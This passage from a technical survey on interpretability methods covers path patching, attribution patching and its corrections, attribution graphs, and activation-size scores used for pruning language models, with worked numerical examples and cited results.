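|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
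| 16 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 15, correcting the name tokens fixes most of the problem. Soon afterwards it makes little difference, because information about the names has already moved to the markers. A probe could identify the name from the marker's activations at layer 0, long before the layers where blocking mattered.

Attention weights were a fair guide to which layers were involved, but not to the effect of ablating individual heads. Across 13 four-layer windows, the average attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. Across the 448 individual heads, attention to names correlated at only 0.01 with the effect of ablating the head. One head put 74.8% of its attention on the name, but ablating any single head changed how often the model followed the name by at most 8.8 points.

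The contrast is less clear than it looks from these figures. The windows overlap, so there are fewer than 13 independent measurements. Blocking also removes only attention to the name, while ablating a head removes everything that varies in its output. When many heads carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even if its attention weights correctly show what it reads. The questions were synthetic, and all the models had the same architecture.

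Khan and colleagues also tested a version of the model trained on questions with altered names, which followed the name only 11.2% of the time. Blocking the markers' attention to descriptions raised this to 55.9%. Training had therefore not removed the connection from names to markers, but the descriptions now outweighed it. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed this.

### Subtracting what one layer wrote

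Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can also remove a single layer's contribution from what a chosen later layer reads. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, do this by recording the stream h(s) before layer s and h(s + 1) after it. The layer's contribution is

c(s) = h(s + 1) − h(s)

They then replace a later layer's input h(l) with h(l) − c(s) and recompute only layer l. If layer l normally writes u and now writes u′, the effect is

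D = ‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

A value of 0 means the subtraction changed nothing, and a value of 1 means the change has the same length as the layer's normal contribution. The layers between s and l keep their original outputs, including anything they computed from c(s), so D measures only the direct connection. Skipping layer s altogether would also change those layers' outputs, mixing direct and indirect effects.

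The team worked mainly with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later layers depended more on the contributions of the middle layers than on those of the outermost layers. This was also true when the team subtracted a layer's contribution only at the tokens the model generated. They present these results as heat maps and give no average effect sizes in the text.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, had used a similar method on Llama 3.1 70B. They found that only some pairs of layers interact strongly, and that these pairs need not be close together. When they skipped whole layers instead, those in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, though they still mattered for the model's output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction independently of one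 another. (Their printed formula for the subtraction method subtracts the whole stream at layer s, but the accompanying text describes removing only that layer's contribution.)

Subtracting c(s) replaces it with zero, which removes the constant part of the layer's contribution as well as the part that varies with the input. If the layer writes a massive activation, removing it can greatly change what layer l receives, even though the activation carries almost no information about the text. A large D is therefore evidence of influence, but not necessarily of information flow. To test whether information about a chosen variable flows through the connection, one would replace c(s) with the same layer's contribution on a matched prompt.

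### Testing many paths together

A path can pass through several connections, and one may want to know whether a proposed set of paths explains a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to do this. A network with two layers f and g and a residual stream computes

Output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label produces

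Output = x1 + f(x2) + g(x3 + f(x4))

Researchers can test the claim that g doesn't use what f wrote by replacing only x4 with another input. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. To test several supposedly unimportant paths, they replace the input to all of them together.

The team used this method to test the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text and the model now sees "N", an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In the simplest account, the induction head's key comes from another head that records the previous token, while its query and value come directly from the token embeddings.

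These paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. On this scale, 0% is as inaccurate as assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100% matches the original error on every example. Allowing for first-layer heads that transform a token's own information raised the figure to 48.6%. Even in this small model, the simple paths were a useful outline but left out much of what the heads did.

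Each block doubles the number of paths, because a path can go through the block or around it. GPT-2 Small has 24 attention and feed-forward blocks, so it has 2^24 (about 16.8 million) paths at a single token position. Counting each layer's 12 attention heads separately gives 26 choices per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths, without including movement between tokens.

Patching single connections avoids most of this growth but still takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can affect the later head's query, key or value. That makes 28,512 connections, even without separating them by token position, and path patching needs additional runs of the model for each one.

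## Estimating flow from gradients and attribution graphs

Researchers can use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection from a few runs of the model, instead of patching connections one at a time. The estimates are often close, but they can miss very important components.

### Gradient times change

Let a be a component's activation on one prompt, a′ its activation on a matched prompt, and δ = a′ − a the change between them. Let M be the quantity that researchers measure at the output, such as a logit difference. Exact activation patching replaces a with a′ and measures

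effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Very close to a, M behaves like a straight line whose slope is the gradient g. M(a + δ) is then roughly M(a) + g · δ, and subtracting M(a) leaves

estimated effect = g · δ

This is attribution patching. It was exact in the two-unit example because the output there is a straight-line function of both units.

An activation level measures only the size of the activation. Attribution patching also uses the output's sensitivity to the activation and the activation's value on a second prompt. An activation that is the same on both prompts scores zero, however large it is. A massive activation that hardly varies between prompts will therefore usually score low too, unless the output is very sensitive to it.

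The method takes little compute because a single backward pass computes the gradient with respect to every activation in the network. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-weight version of Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and exact patching would need a forward pass for each.

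Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to single connections. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored 32,491 connections in GPT-2 this way in 1.6 seconds, using 100 examples.

Kramár's team recommends using the estimates as a filter, then patching the highest-scoring components exactly. This catches components whose estimates are too high, but it misses important components whose estimates are near zero, because researchers wouldn't go on to patch them.

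### A gradient taken where the curve is flat

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose that a unit's input is 6 on one prompt and −6 on the other, and that its output is σ(x). The output falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of about −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates

0.0025 × (−12) ≈ −0.03

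The estimate misses 97% of the effect. Starting from the other prompt wouldn't help, because the slope at −6 is the same.

Attention weights can behave this way. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid of its attention score. If a head gives the token nearly all its attention on one prompt and almost none on the other, the gradient is therefore close to zero on both prompts. Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B whose estimates were very low, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot.

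To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the sigmoid example, this replaces the gradient estimate of −0.03 with the true change of −0.995. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement on the Pythia-12B attention components they examined.

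### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can also receive a low estimate because two of its effects almost cancel. Suppose it raises a logit by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient method overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total.

To reduce such misses, Kramár's team repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries one of two opposing effects, the other becomes visible. The team examined three neurons whose rankings improved drastically with this method. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as would be expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been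 between indirect routes.

### Correcting for curvature

Both failures happen because M is a curve and the estimate treats it as a straight line. Zhang and Wang write the error as

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L between the original and changed activations, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. For small changes, the first term therefore makes up most of the error.

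One can compute Hδ with a second backward pass, without ever writing out the whole table H. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate gives the corrected one. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives their reliability score:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

Despite its name, a high score is a warning. A score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate itself.

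For the sigmoid, the correction is about −0.18, which gives a reliability score of 6. The score rightly flags the estimate, but the corrected value is still only −0.21. The curvature at an input of 6 reveals little about the steep part of the curve near 0. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into equal steps and recalculate the gradient and the curvature at the start of each one. Applied to the sigmoid, this gives:

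| Steps | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −1.56 |
| 3 | −0.87 |
| 5 | −0.99 |

With two steps, the second starts at 0, where the curve is steepest, and the calculation wrongly assumes that the curve stays that steep until −6. With five steps, the estimate is within 0.004 of the true change.

Zhang and Wang compared a component's local curvature, such as the bend in a neuron's own activation function, with the curvature of the output, which depends on all later layers. The output curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Corrections based only on local curvature, which might seem simpler, left errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

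They use this result to argue that earlier repairs, including the one by Kramár's team, are incomplete. Their direct comparison with that method is less convincing because they had to write their own version of it, and their description of the layer-blocking step doesn't match the original. They suppress gradients at components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár's team blocks each layer in turn.

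### How much the corrections help

The main tests compare estimates with exact patching on the five attention heads that have the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task is to complete a sentence with Mary or John. The "years" task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer a later year. The last column is for integrated gradients, an older method that averages gradients along a path.

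| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

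In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error, for the same reason that two steps overshoot in the sigmoid example. Using five steps removes this increase, but the error is barely lower than with no correction. On factual prompts, all the methods leave large errors.

These figures are less favorable than the paper's headline reductions of 72–90% for attention heads. Those reductions are medians over all heads, most of which matter little. The five heads that matter most tend to be the ones a researcher wants to measure.

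Better estimates can still change which heads appear in a circuit. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 has a true effect of 0.765 on the names task, which ranks it 7th. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a search for the top 20 would have missed it. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On the years task, five-step correction raised the share of the true top five heads that the method found from 70.1% to 83.2%.

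The reliability score helps decide where to use the extra computation, but the threshold matters. At 0.1, correcting only the flagged components on GPT-2's names task gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. At 0.3, on other tests, the flagged components made up 7–19% of the total, and correcting them lowered the median error by only 10–30%. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

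According to the paper's appendix, the software computes the correction quickly by multiplying H by the changes in all components together and then reading off a separate correction for each component. Each correction therefore includes interactions with the other changes, which are absent when one patches a component alone. Suppose the output is A × B and both units go from 1 to 2. Patching A alone raises the output by exactly 1, as attribution patching predicts, but the combined calculation would add another 0.5. The errors in the table come from comparisons with exact patches, so they remain valid, but the formula for a single component doesn't guarantee that the combined version is accurate.

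### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Integrated gradients takes many small steps from a to a′, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by δ. For a smooth function, the result converges to the exact effect as the number of steps increases. Ten steps give −0.994 for the sigmoid.

The compute required depends on whether one moves the components separately or together. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, taking ten steps for each head separately requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang did not run this because they estimated it would take about 25 GPU-days for one task. Moving all the components together needs only ten passes, but each component's score then reflects changes in the others as well.

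With the same nominal compute per head, integrated gradients and five-step correction performed about equally on seven of nine tasks in smaller models, and the correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang claim that five-step correction is also more accurate than a version of integrated gradients that uses 3.5 times as much compute on Pythia-410M's names task, with an error of 18.0% against 18.5%. But the ten-step version of integrated gradients, which uses less compute, had an error of 17.3%. Integrated gradients should improve with more steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency, and it is unclear why the error levels off near 18%.

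MIB, a public benchmark, tests whole circuits instead of single heads. It has two measures of how well the circuits a method chooses reproduce the model's behaviour. Five-step correction beat both plain attribution patching and the all-together version of integrated gradients on both measures in five of six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the names task. Integrated gradients scored 3.29 there on the measure for which higher is better, against 2.15 for the correction and 1.28 for plain attribution patching. Plain attribution patching did best there on the other measure.

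Relevance patching (RelP) replaces gradients with other coefficients for passing importance backwards through each layer. Zhang and Wang credit it with producing more faithful circuits but left it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

### Activation plateaus

All these methods work best when the output changes smoothly between the two inputs. In GPT-2 Large, the output sometimes hardly changes at first and then switches abruptly.

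To see this, researchers took two prompts that differed only in the last token and recorded the activation at that token in an early layer. They moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and ran the rest of the model at each point. For an output x, and outputs A and B on the two original prompts, they calculated

relative distance = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

which goes from 0 to 1. For some pairs of prompts it rose fairly steadily. For others it stayed near 0 for much of the way, jumped, and then stayed near 1. The flat parts are activation plateaus. A small push from either end has almost no effect there, so a gradient at that point suggests that the model ignores the activation, even though a larger push would change the output completely.

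The plateaus became flatter and the jumps sharper with more layers between the change and the output. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The feed-forward blocks were also most sensitive to their inputs around the jump. The flat gradients in this experiment therefore had a different cause from those in Pythia-12B, which came from saturated attention weights.

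Taking several steps doesn't always solve the problem. If the earlier sigmoid were ten times steeper, the true change from 6 to −6 would be almost exactly −1. The five-step correction would start its steps at 6, 3.6, 1.2, −1.2 and −3.6, where the curve is flat, and return about −0.0003. Ten-step integrated gradients would include the point 0 and return about −3. The steps must be small compared with the width of the jump, but that width isn't known in advance.

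### Learning from a few exact measurements

Exact patching works regardless of the shape of the curve, so another option is to patch some components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) does this in two ways.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The team patches a sample of components whose estimates range from low to high, then adds the median error to every unchecked estimate. For instance, if three sampled estimates were too low by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the team would add 0.03 to the others. It uses the remaining measurements to check the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, compared with using the same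 computing time only to check the largest estimates.

A component's estimation error tends to be similar across prompts of the same kind. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues measured each component's typical error on separate prompts and used it to correct the estimate of that component's average effect on new ones. For factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75–79%, without any exact patching on the new prompts. They expect the method to save more computation than the initial measurements require within a few thousand prompts.

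The correction for a single prompt is modest and treats all unchecked components alike, so it can't fix an unusually bad estimate for one important head. The correction for average effects can fix such an estimate, but only if the new prompts resemble those used to learn the errors.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching scores the parts a model already has, such as heads and neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even a correct score may be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, replaces the feed-forward blocks with simpler units and graphs how these units affect one another on one prompt.

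The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce what the feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

The substitution is imperfect. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. With it in place of the feed-forward blocks, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The team chose prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.)

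To study a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a corrected version:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the factors by which normalization scales each vector.
2. Hold these recorded values fixed.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real feed-forward block.

This version reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error terms make up the difference. As Ameisen's team points out, the match doesn't show that the two compute the answer the same way.

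The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. With attention and normalization fixed, the total input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is its linear effect on the target's input, added up over every route that doesn't pass through another feature. A source with an activation of 4 and a linear effect of 0.5 has an edge weight of 2. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any route that leads back to one simply stops there.

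This is gradient times change with zero as the baseline. Zero is a more natural baseline for these features than for ordinary neurons, because nearly all the features are inactive at any given token. But an edge still measures influence in general, so a feature that is equally active on two matched prompts can have a strong edge in both graphs while carrying no information about how the prompts differ.

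A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The team's pruning method typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.

### Testing a graph by intervention

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and lead to features for a sum ending in 5. Others respond to the approximate size of the numbers and lead to features for a sum of about 92. The two paths together produce 95.

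Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The experiment supports two largely separate paths, but the details of the wrong answers are harder to explain.

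In the 18-layer model, the team traced the completion "basketball" for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but affected the other group much less, as expected of parallel paths. The team describes the results across prompts as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Reversing a feature is a stronger change than removing it, so these tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its usual size.

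In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs on models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs only "partially" reveal the model's steps.

### What fixed attention hides

Holding attention weights fixed makes the graph linear, but it also removes every effect that works by changing where a head attends. Information Flow Routes has the same limitation.

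An example from Ameisen's team shows what this can leave out. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows almost no influence from "National". The team suspects that this word matters mainly by affecting attention. Their interventions couldn't test the idea because they also held attention at its original values.

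Ordinary attribution patching includes these effects because its gradients pass through the attention calculation, though it can underestimate them when the attention weights saturate.

In principle, one can apply the same kind of decomposition to attention. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and with normalization fixed, both are sums of contributions from earlier features. If features P and Q contribute to the query and R and S to the key, then

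score = P · R + P · S + Q · R + Q · S

Each term is the amount one pair of features adds to the score. Elhage and colleagues had studied attention heads by separating where they attend from what they copy, and Ameisen's team points to that approach as a way to fill the gap. Listing pairs of features makes the explanation much larger, since the number of pairs grows with the product of the number of features on each side. Because of the softmax, a token's final attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

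In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) extend graph methods to models with up to 70 billion weights but still list missing attention circuits as a limitation. They also report that 15–20% of the variation in activations remains unexplained, and that their validation is partly circular because it uses the same kind of ablation that they used to select the circuits.

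### Finding reasoning errors from the shape of a graph

A graph may be useful even when nobody can interpret all of it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps look different.

The researchers replaced each feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its own transcoder and made a graph for every step of the model's written reasoning. From each graph they calculated summary statistics, such as the number of active features, how strongly these influenced the output, and how densely they connected to one another. A classifier used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong. A program checked the arithmetic and Boolean logic steps. For GSM8K, a larger language model labeled the steps as right or wrong, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part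 of the labels by hand.

The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative | Better of two activation probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The best alternatives used only the model's output scores. The probes, which received the average activation over each step, did little better than chance. Graphs therefore contain a signal that these averages lack. However, the graph classifier also received information about the model's final probabilities, so the graph's structure may not explain all of the classifier's success.

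The classifier is far from a practical error detector. To catch 95% of the errors, it would also flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine use and present it as a research tool. They also found that the signs of an error differ greatly between tasks.

Predicting an error from a graph doesn't show that the graph has identified its cause, just as decoding a property doesn't show that the network uses it. Zhao's team reports correcting faulty reasoning in exploratory experiments by changing individual transcoder features. This is more direct evidence that some of the features identified from the graphs were involved in the mistakes.

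## When activation size is a sound guide to flow

Under some conditions, activation size ranks components correctly even though it leaves out the output's sensitivity and the activation's value on a comparison input, both of which attribution patching uses.

### From size to contribution

Suppose that several components have activations a(1), a(2) and so on, with baselines b(1), b(2) and so on. Let g(1), g(2) and so on be the sensitivities, meaning the change in the output per unit of each activation. If the output is a straight-line function of the activations, then

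output change = g(1) × (a(1) − b(1)) + g(2) × (a(2) − b(2)) + …

Each product is one component's contribution. Take three components with activations of 10, 5 and 2:

| Component | Activation | Baseline | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

A has the largest activation and C the smallest, but C accounts for 6 of the total change of 7. B contributes nothing because its activation equals its baseline.

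If every baseline is zero and every sensitivity is the same, each contribution is the same multiple of its activation, so ranking by size is correct. If baselines are zero but the output is more sensitive to the smaller of two activations, the larger one still contributes more as long as the ratio of their sizes is greater than the ratio of their sensitivities. A and C don't meet this condition, because A is five times as large as C but the output is 30 times as sensitive to C. If sensitivities differed by at most a factor of three, a tenfold difference in size would be enough to show which activation contributes more, but a twofold difference would not.

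Comparing a component's activation with zero measures its influence, as in ablation. To measure information flow, we need to compare the activation with the component's value on a matched input. Activation size is therefore a sound guide to flow only if the components' values on the matched input are close to zero.

Real networks are nonlinear, but the contributions still add up to the full change in the output if one moves all the components together and averages the gradients along the way, as in integrated gradients.

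### Conditions and checks

Ranking by size is safe under six conditions, and researchers can test each one.

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| Zero is a suitable baseline | Replace activations with their averages or their values on a matched input, and compare the ranking with the one from zeroing |
| Sensitivities are similar | Multiply each activation by its gradient and see whether the ranking changes |
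| Vectors point in directions that matter equally | Compute the cosine between each vector and the gradient at that point |
| Contributions don't cancel | Remove parts of a set as well as the whole set, and look for parts that have a larger effect than the whole |
| Components don't back each other up | Remove components separately and together, and look for a joint effect larger than the sum |
| Components don't gate one another | Measure one component's effect at several values of the others |

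The baseline check worked well in most of the models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each grammatical rule, the researchers selected the top 1% of units and replaced their activations with either zero or an average. In five models, the losses of accuracy from the two replacements had correlations of 0.988–0.999. Average activations in those models were very close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero. (The paper describes its average both as a figure for all units together and as each unit's typical value. Only the second would test the baseline of a particular unit.)

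Sensitivities depend on which output one measures. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads by how much removing each one worsened a model's predictions of certain tokens. The models answered school mathematics problems after writing out their reasoning. Scores based on the answer tokens were almost useless, because the written reasoning already contained the answer and the models could copy it with near certainty. In one model with 1.5 billion weights, a single head received 97% of the total score. When Mishra removed the lowest-scoring heads, that model's accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower with scores based on answer tokens than with scores based on reasoning tokens. The difference was 32.2 points in another model of the same size. Results for two larger models were inconclusive.

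A test that removes several components at once can miss them if their effects cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this when they split a model's weights into simple pieces. They weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts, and also search for the combination of amounts that changes the output most. The output should stay nearly the same in both tests.

Mishra looked for cancellation among feed-forward neurons in the first 1.5-billion-weight model. Removing a whole group of 100 neurons made predictions worse for 45 of the 50 groups tested. But in every group, the effects of removing the neurons one at a time added up to an improvement. Mishra attributes this mismatch to cancellation. However, opposing effects that simply added up would give the same total either way, so cancellation alone can't explain it. The neurons' effects may depend on one another, or the mismatch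 may come from measurement error, since the median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024 and Mishra estimates that the smallest measurable effect is 0.0001.

Group size also affected how repeatable the scores were. Mishra ranked the components separately on two halves of the data, and the two rankings correlated at 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. Removing neurons one at a time is therefore a poor way to check whether their activation levels are informative in a model like this.

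The last two conditions often fail in transformers, because of self-repair and because attention weights control how much of each value vector gets through.

### A comparison with physical stocks

The difference between an amount and a flow is familiar from queues and chemistry. These are only comparisons, but they show why a large amount need not mean a large flow. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, states that in a steady state

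stock = throughput × residence time

Throughput is the number of items that pass through a warehouse per hour, and residence time is how long an item stays on average. A warehouse holding 100 items that each stay 50 hours has a throughput of 2 items per hour, while one holding 10 items that each stay 1 hour has a throughput of 10. The first has more stock but lower throughput because its items stay longer. Comparing stock is a reliable way to compare throughput only when residence times are similar, and comparing activation sizes likewise requires similar sensitivities.

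Biochemists face this problem with metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use up. The University of Utah's *Metabolites go on journeys* defines metabolic flux as the passage of a metabolite through a pathway over time. Concentration doesn't measure flux, because it can rise when production speeds up or consumption slows, as *Methods and Guidelines for Metabolism Studies* points out. *Defining the oxysterolome* reports that two oxysterols, which are relatives of cholesterol, build up in mice that lack the enzyme Cyp7b1. The mice have lost an important way of breaking these oxysterols down, so the higher levels don't indicate higher production. Conversely, a metabolite can stay scarce despite a large flux if cells use it as fast as they make it.

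Researchers therefore trace metabolites by supplying nutrients that contain unusual isotopes and measuring where the labelled atoms end up. Citrate, for example, can come from glucose or glutamine, and its concentration doesn't show which. But levels remain useful alongside a tracer. According to *Tracing metabolic flux in vivo*, the labelling of a product made from a single precursor gives only a fraction, and researchers need the pool size to convert it into a rate. *Pool size measurements facilitate the determination of fluxes at branching points* reports that, where a pathway splits, estimating the flow down each branch while the labelling is still changing also requires pool sizes, unless another measurement of flux is available.

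Activation patching resembles tracing in that researchers change one piece of information and follow the difference. But molecules are conserved as they move between pools, while a network can copy or erase information, so no equation like Little's law relates the size of an activation to the information that passes through it. A single run of a network also has no steady state, since each block processes a given token only once. A massive activation is perhaps the closest thing to a large stock with little throughput.

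### When zero means that nothing was sent

Activation size is the most reliable guide to flow when it is zero. An inactive ReLU neuron has an activation of exactly zero. The next layer receives that activation multiplied by a weight, and the product is zero whatever the weight is. This rules out any contribution from the neuron on that input, even if its sensitivity is unknown.

An inactive neuron can still be informative because its being off can distinguish one input from another. If its activation is 0 on one input and 4 on a matched one, later computation may respond to that difference, even though the neuron adds nothing to the next layer's sum on the first input. Many language models use smoother activation functions such as SiLU, which rarely output exactly zero. In these models, a very small activation can still matter if the output is very sensitive to it.

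Zero is a natural baseline for sparse autoencoder features, as it is for the features in attribution graphs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied ten features in layer 9 of GPT-2 that respond to particular names when the model completes sentences about Mary and John. Each feature was 28 to 48 units more active when its preferred name was the right answer. Removing a feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on sentences with that answer and had almost no effect on the others. Activation levels therefore correctly indicated which sentences each feature mattered in.

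Activation levels were less informative about how much the model relied on these features. Removing the five most selective ones together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.47 and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. The averages include sentences with other names, which dilutes the effect, but the model clearly had other ways to find the answer.

### Choosing weights to remove

The best practical evidence for scores based on size comes from pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights, heads or layers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda that scores each weight w by

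score = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of the list of values that the weight's input takes over a sample of text. Older methods removed the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. Suppose a neuron computes

y = 0.1 × x(1) + 2 × x(2)

and that x(1) is 100 and x(2) is 1. Removing the smaller weight changes y by 10, while removing the larger one changes it by only 2. Wanda scores the weights at 10 and 2, so it would remove the larger one.

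The method works under unusually favourable conditions. It compares only weights that feed the same neuron, where the inputs combine in a weighted sum. The sum's sensitivity to each input is therefore the weight itself, and the baseline is zero because pruning removes the connection. If only one weight is removed, its squared score equals the squared change in the sum, totalled over the sample text.

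Wanda doesn't account for how the effects of removing several weights combine. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 1 and −1, removing both weights changes nothing, but each weight gets the same score as it would alone. SparseGPT, an earlier method, accounts for these relationships and also adjusts the remaining weights. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests after each method removed half of the weights.

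| Model | Unpruned | Smallest weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 59.7% | 51.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 67.3% |

Including the size of the inputs avoided much of the damage in every model, and SparseGPT's more complicated calculation added little. These results are from 2023 and don't cover long written reasoning. In 2026, Mishra called pruning of this kind "reasoning-blind". When Mishra removed the attention heads with the smallest weights from a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, accuracy fell to about 1%. That test didn't use activations, so it is evidence against pruning by weight size alone, not against Wanda.

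Wanda's success is evidence about influence more than information flow. Wanda gives a large input a high score even if the input never changes. That suits pruning, because removing the input would shift the neuron's output on every text. The 2021 pruning study also multiplied each weight by a quantity measured at its input, but that quantity measured how much information the input carried about a message, not how large it was.

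### Choosing layers to remove

A second kind of score measures how much a layer changes the residual stream. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call theirs Block Influence:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine between the stream before and after the layer

A layer that leaves the direction of every stream vector unchanged scores 0, even if it doubles their length. This suits models that normalize the stream before each block reads it. Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest scores. Without 10 of its 40 layers, Llama 2 13B scored 52.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 55.0 for the full model. (The paper's main table gives a higher score of 54.7 for the pruned model.)

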